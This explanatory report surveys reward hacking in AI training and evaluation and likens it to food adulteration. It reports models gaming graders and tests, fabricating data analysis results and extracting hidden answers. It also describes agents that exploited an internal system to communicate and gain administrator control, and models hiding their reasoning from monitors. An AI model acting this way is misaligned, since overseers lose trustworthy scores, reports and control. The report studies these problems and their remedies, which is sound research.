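Answers scored by rubric show the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a cheap language model as the grader. Every 20 training steps, that grader and a stronger one that cost 20 times as much both scored the model's answers to a separate set of questions.

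Both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2%. It then declined, while the weaker grader's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger grader's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46%.

If the stronger grader were merely stricter, its scores would be lower throughout, but they would not fall while the other grader's rose. It could still have been making new mistakes as the answers changed, so Yang and colleagues also examined the answers and found that they had become more like templates.

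*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the problem as a sum:

grader's score = true quality + bias + random error

In reward hacking, training raises the bias term in the score while true quality stays level or falls. The formula resembles the one for adulterated milk, *q* + *ka*, in which an additive raises the reading. Experimenters cannot directly observe true quality here, so they must substitute a better grader.

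Mahmoud and colleagues compared a weak grader with a strong one. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria for which a model had newly earned credit and had three leading language models check whether the credit was deserved. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three rejected it.

| Grader used in training | Field | New credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
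| Weak | Science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

On an untrained model's answers, the weak grader agreed with the majority of the three judges on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. These figures were a poor guide to what happened once training favoured answers that the grader wrongly accepted. The grader's most common error was to give credit for a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one.

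Using the strong grader largely fixed that problem, but not the flaws in the rubrics. The three judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 86% of questions when they used the medical rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained about one point for completeness but lost nearly three for conciseness, 0.9 for factual correctness and 1.0 for overall quality.

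The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults. A longer answer could therefore score higher even if some of it was false. Mahmoud and colleagues treat this as a correlation and ran each training setup only once. The judges were language models, though they agreed with human experts about as well as experts usually agree with each other.

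Yang and colleagues chose criteria at random, as a honey laboratory might choose its tests. They ignored 30% or 50% of the rubric at each training step, so that no single criterion always earned a reward. On science questions, the stronger grader's average score late in training was 57.4% when half of the criteria were ignored, compared with 50.4% when all were used, but this was still well below its peak of almost 70%. *RubricArmor* repairs faults in rubrics before training begins, which can be combined with random selection.

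### One model with three time horizons

Reward hacking also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR, a non-profit research group, estimates a model's 50% time horizon. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), this is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It does not measure how long the model can keep running.

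In June 2026, METR reported that it had detected a higher rate of cheating on software tasks by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with the same standard software for running agents (METR 2026). METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer.

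| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR usually uses the first treatment. It may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not taken a shortcut. The last treatment credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval is so wide.

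METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from the general trend and other benchmark scores, which came from OpenAI, that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### Correct programs that fail

Automatic tests can also raise false alarms. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real software projects, which experts selected from a larger set to exclude unfair ones. A model receives a description of the fault and the existing code, but not the tests its repair must pass. By early 2026, progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

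To find out whether the models or the tests were at fault, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports that at least 59.4% of the problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

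| Problem | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the description doesn't mention | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description doesn't request | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

The detailed account is slightly broader than the headline because it also includes faults in the problem descriptions. In one case, the tests required a function name that the description didn't give, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. In another, the tests covered three separate faults, but the description mentioned only one.

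The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which a model had found difficult. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If no correct solution could pass those, a model that solved all the others would score about 84%, so a model at 80.9% would have little room to improve honestly.

A model could still pass some of the faulty tests if the answers were in its training data. OpenAI probed three recent models, its own and ones from Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the problem statement did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software. A good programmer who had never seen the answer would fail a test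 with such an unstated requirement.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too and withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review with a final human check found faults in 27% of the 731 public tasks, while software engineers found them in 34%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are faulty.

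By then the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may reflect tests that were too easy. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests accept incomplete repairs. Other passes may reflect copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the research firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' own records of past changes.

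## How far the comparison between food fraud and AI training holds

Comparing watered milk with a reward-hacking model depends on an argument that mentions neither chemistry nor computers:

1. The people who judge an item cannot observe the target quality directly.
2. In ordinary cases, a score tracks that quality.
3. Something searches for high scores.
4. High scores without the quality are easier to reach than high scores with it.
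5. So the search tends to find high scores without the quality.

### Where the premises fail

Whether anyone can observe the quality often depends on cost. Amino acid analysis comes close to measuring milk protein itself, but a dairy can't afford to run it on every tanker. Honey is harder to test because a pure enough syrup may leave no detectable trace.

The gap between proxy and quality varies more in AI training than in food testing. A computer can check the final answer to many mathematics problems exactly, which leaves little gap except when a model reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. *VeriGate* (2026) reports that training a model against a learned grader of its reasoning steps, without that exact check, raised the grader's score rapidly but left the exact score for final answers nearly flat.

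Software is somewhere in between. A theorem from 1953 shows that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it behaves as required. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) cites this theorem but stresses the more practical difficulty that people often can't say everything they want until they see a program that lacks it.

A score may also be a poor measure of quality even before anyone tries to raise it. Nitrogen was a good guide to protein in unadulterated milk, but one cheap grading model that Mahmoud and colleagues considered wrongly credited 37% of medical criteria in answers from a model they had not yet trained. They didn't use that grader for training.

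Reinforcement learning always includes a search, but some people who face a weak test don't look for a way to beat it. In 2008, most of China's formula producers had no lots that tested positive for melamine.

Cheating isn't always the easier way to a high score. The Qwen Team compared coding attempts in an environment from which it had already removed some shortcuts. Agents passed 72% of the time when they retrieved an existing solution and 41% when they tampered with the testing software, compared with 60% overall. However, they may have tampered mainly on problems they couldn't solve.

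Cheating becomes more attractive when honest work gets harder, just as melamine does when protein gets more expensive. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models and found exploit rates between 0% and 13.9%. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions.

### Intent, feedback and control

A fraudster intends to deceive the buyer, but a trained system may not. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that reward hacking often means optimising an objective exactly as its designers specified it.

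An engineered adulterant can be identified by asking whether anyone would still add it if buyers used a different test. The same question works for trained models, and it doesn't depend on intent. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used reward models to train one model to reply to counselling clients and another to write stories. By the end of training, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", up from almost none, and nearly all the stories contained the word "galactic". Nobody wanted either habit, but both spread because training against those reward models favoured them.

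Other cases look more deliberate. In 72% of the reward hacking episodes Thaman recorded, the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale. One model made up the results of a data analysis and described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". This shows that the shortcut was part of its reasoning, but it's weak evidence of an aim to deceive, because the wording presents the fabrication as ordinary work.

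A model in training also gets far more feedback than a syrup maker, who has to pay for each laboratory report and wait for it. Baldo and colleagues' fairly small runs scored 512 answers at each of 200 steps, or 102,400 in all. Mahmoud and colleagues went through 12,519 medical questions five times. If they scored 16 answers per question each time, as Baldo and colleagues did, that would be about a million scores. So much feedback can reinforce an advantage too small for a person to notice, such as one that comes from the first word of a reply.

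AI developers can record every attempt a model makes during training, which gives them an advantage over food inspectors. European officials sampled only a minority of honey consignments and never saw the trial blends that sellers had rejected.

Developers also control both the test and the model, whereas a food regulator can change the test but can't retrain the sellers. The coding agents described in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) sometimes downloaded a published repair instead of working one out. In response, the developers changed the agents' environment and added training examples that corrected this kind of reasoning.

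During training, a developer has no reason to fool its own grader. Once it advertises a benchmark score to customers, it has a seller's interest in the result, so independent testing matters more.

### Remedies with the same function

Penalising a known cheat resembles setting a limit for melamine. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a fixed penalty for each reward hack detected in training. Increasing the penalty cut the hacking rate from 38% to 15% on one set of programming problems outside the training task, and from 14% to 3% on another. But the penalty only works if the hack can be recognised, just as a melamine limit only works if a laboratory can detect melamine.

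Baldo and colleagues kept extending their list of penalties. Every five steps, a language model read 32 answers and looked for undesirable habits that the reward model seemed to favour. It could then propose one new penalty, and a second model applied the whole list to every answer. External benchmarks gave better final scores with the penalties than without them:

| Task | Reward model alone | With changing penalties |
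|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing | 54.8 | 60.5 |

The penalties reduced the unwanted habits but did not eliminate them. Counselling replies still showed nearly two of the listed habits on average, compared with more than four under the reward model alone. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the habits they had found, but hacking still occurred, much as food adulterators can still use other nitrogen compounds when melamine is banned.

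Penalties can also teach a model to hide the evidence. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) warns that a model may disguise its written reasoning and go on cheating if developers build a monitor of that reasoning into its reward. This is close to a syrup maker removing a marker.

A better grader is more like a true-protein test, because it can reject a bad answer without a list of known cheats. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak grader gave about seven times as many wrong credits as their strong one. On a separate benchmark, the medical model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end. Even the strong grader could not make up for what the rubrics left out. A true-protein test has a similar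 gap, since it may accept cheap plant protein in place of milk protein.

The Qwen Team both checked the quality of the tasks and monitored the agent's behaviour. Across three sets of software problems, the share that the agent solved by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share it solved properly rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. If those figures add up to the total pass rate, the total fell from 69% to 61%, and the model would have seemed worse to anyone watching only that rate.

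Hidden tests resemble unannounced retesting. *SpecBench* lets agents see tests of individual features, then uses hidden tests that combine those features. Agents passed almost all the visible tests, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. Some of that gap may come from poor programming rather than reward hacking, because features are harder to combine than to build separately. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) alters published tests so that an agent can't pass by memorising the expected outputs.

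The prospect of an unannounced retest can deter a food seller from cheating. A hidden test has no such effect on AI training, which responds only to scores. If the test is kept out of the reward, it changes the model only when a developer acts on the result. Once the test is part of the reward, training can exploit its weaknesses even if the questions stay hidden.

Expert audits are too slow to score every answer. The Qwen Team considers human experts accurate and hard to fool but says their work cannot scale. Experts can still check an automatic detector. Thaman reviewed 50 attempts that his automatic rules had flagged and 50 that they had not, and found three false alarms and no missed cheating. With a sample that small, the rules could still have missed cheating in about 6% of the unflagged attempts. None of these studies measures whether random expert audits reduce reward hacking during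 training.

### Can developers repair it?

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, treat faulty tests as something developers can repair automatically. They first searched 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks for weaknesses and found working cheats in 409, or 22%.

The repair method first moves the grading to a separate workspace that the agent can't alter. One model then tries to cheat, and another patches the test. Before accepting a patch, the system checks that honest solutions still pass. The process repeats until the first model finds no more ways to cheat or the budget runs out.

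The repairs used GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model than those that later attacked the tests. The table shows how Claude Opus 5 did on 102 tasks.

| State of the tests | Honest attempts that passed | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that succeeded when the attacker could read the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate workspace only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| One repair, without the checks | 83.0% | 18.6% | 72.5% |
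| Repeated repairs, with the checks | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

The separate workspace, like a sealed milk sample, prevents tampering but does little against an attacker who knows the test and can prepare something to pass it. The third row shows that careless repairs caused about a tenth of honest attempts to fail.

Thaman's results also support the view that better test environments help. Simple changes, such as removing files that contained answers, cut exploit rates from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success.

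The Qwen Team takes the opposite view, that reward hacking "is not a bug that can be patched" but an inevitable result of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective. The team had removed later software changes from its training environments and cut off internet access where a task didn't need it, but agents still found shortcuts. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, also calls it inevitable. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, compares fixing these problems to "whack-a-mole", according to Infobae's *El lado oscuro del algoritmo* (2026).

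The Qwen Team argues that any fixed test eventually falls behind an improving model, so developers have to keep changing their tests, even though the team's own drop from 28.6% to 0.6% looks like a successful patch. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) supports part of this argument, since blocking one cheat led the attacker to others that had not appeared before.

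Rogero describes a more serious example from OpenAI. For over two months, its agents exploited an internal software management system, first to exchange messages and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI revoked that control, repaired the weaknesses and continued training. Days later, the agents found another way to communicate through the same system.

It is less clear whether stronger models cheat more often. Rogero concludes that their methods are becoming more sophisticated but that the evidence on frequency is mixed. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that, in one environment, models hacked only above a certain size. One possible explanation, given in the forum post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, is that some cheats are too difficult for weaker models.

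Other studies don't show a rise with capability. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with the weak grader on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of wrong credits rose by about as much as it had with 7 billion. In *SpecBench*, stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests. But the largest gaps grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the program. If developers give stronger models longer tasks, the two effects could cancel out.

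The findings disagree partly because some measure how well a model can cheat and others measure how often it does. Zeng and colleagues told their attacker models to cheat. Without access to the grading code, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 23% of attempts on the original tests, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44% and Claude Opus 5 in 70%. Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, measures how often agents exploit weaknesses while carrying out tasks. It reports rates between 0.7% and 9.5% for five recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

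So a developer can apparently make cheating rare even in a model that could cheat well. But the figures come from only 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan has ties to some of the companies it ranks. It works for several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, though it says it funds its public tests itself. Its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*.

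OpenAI reports a similar improvement from its own testing. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier model Sol. But OpenAI says that evaluation awareness limits what such results show, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere.

Zeng and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing whether repairs can keep up with stronger models. Attacks by models that could read the tests succeeded less often at every stage measured, but Claude Opus 5 still succeeded in 63% of attempts at the end. The attacking models were stronger than the model that made the repairs, but they all already existed, so the experiment can't show how long the repaired tests would withstand later models.
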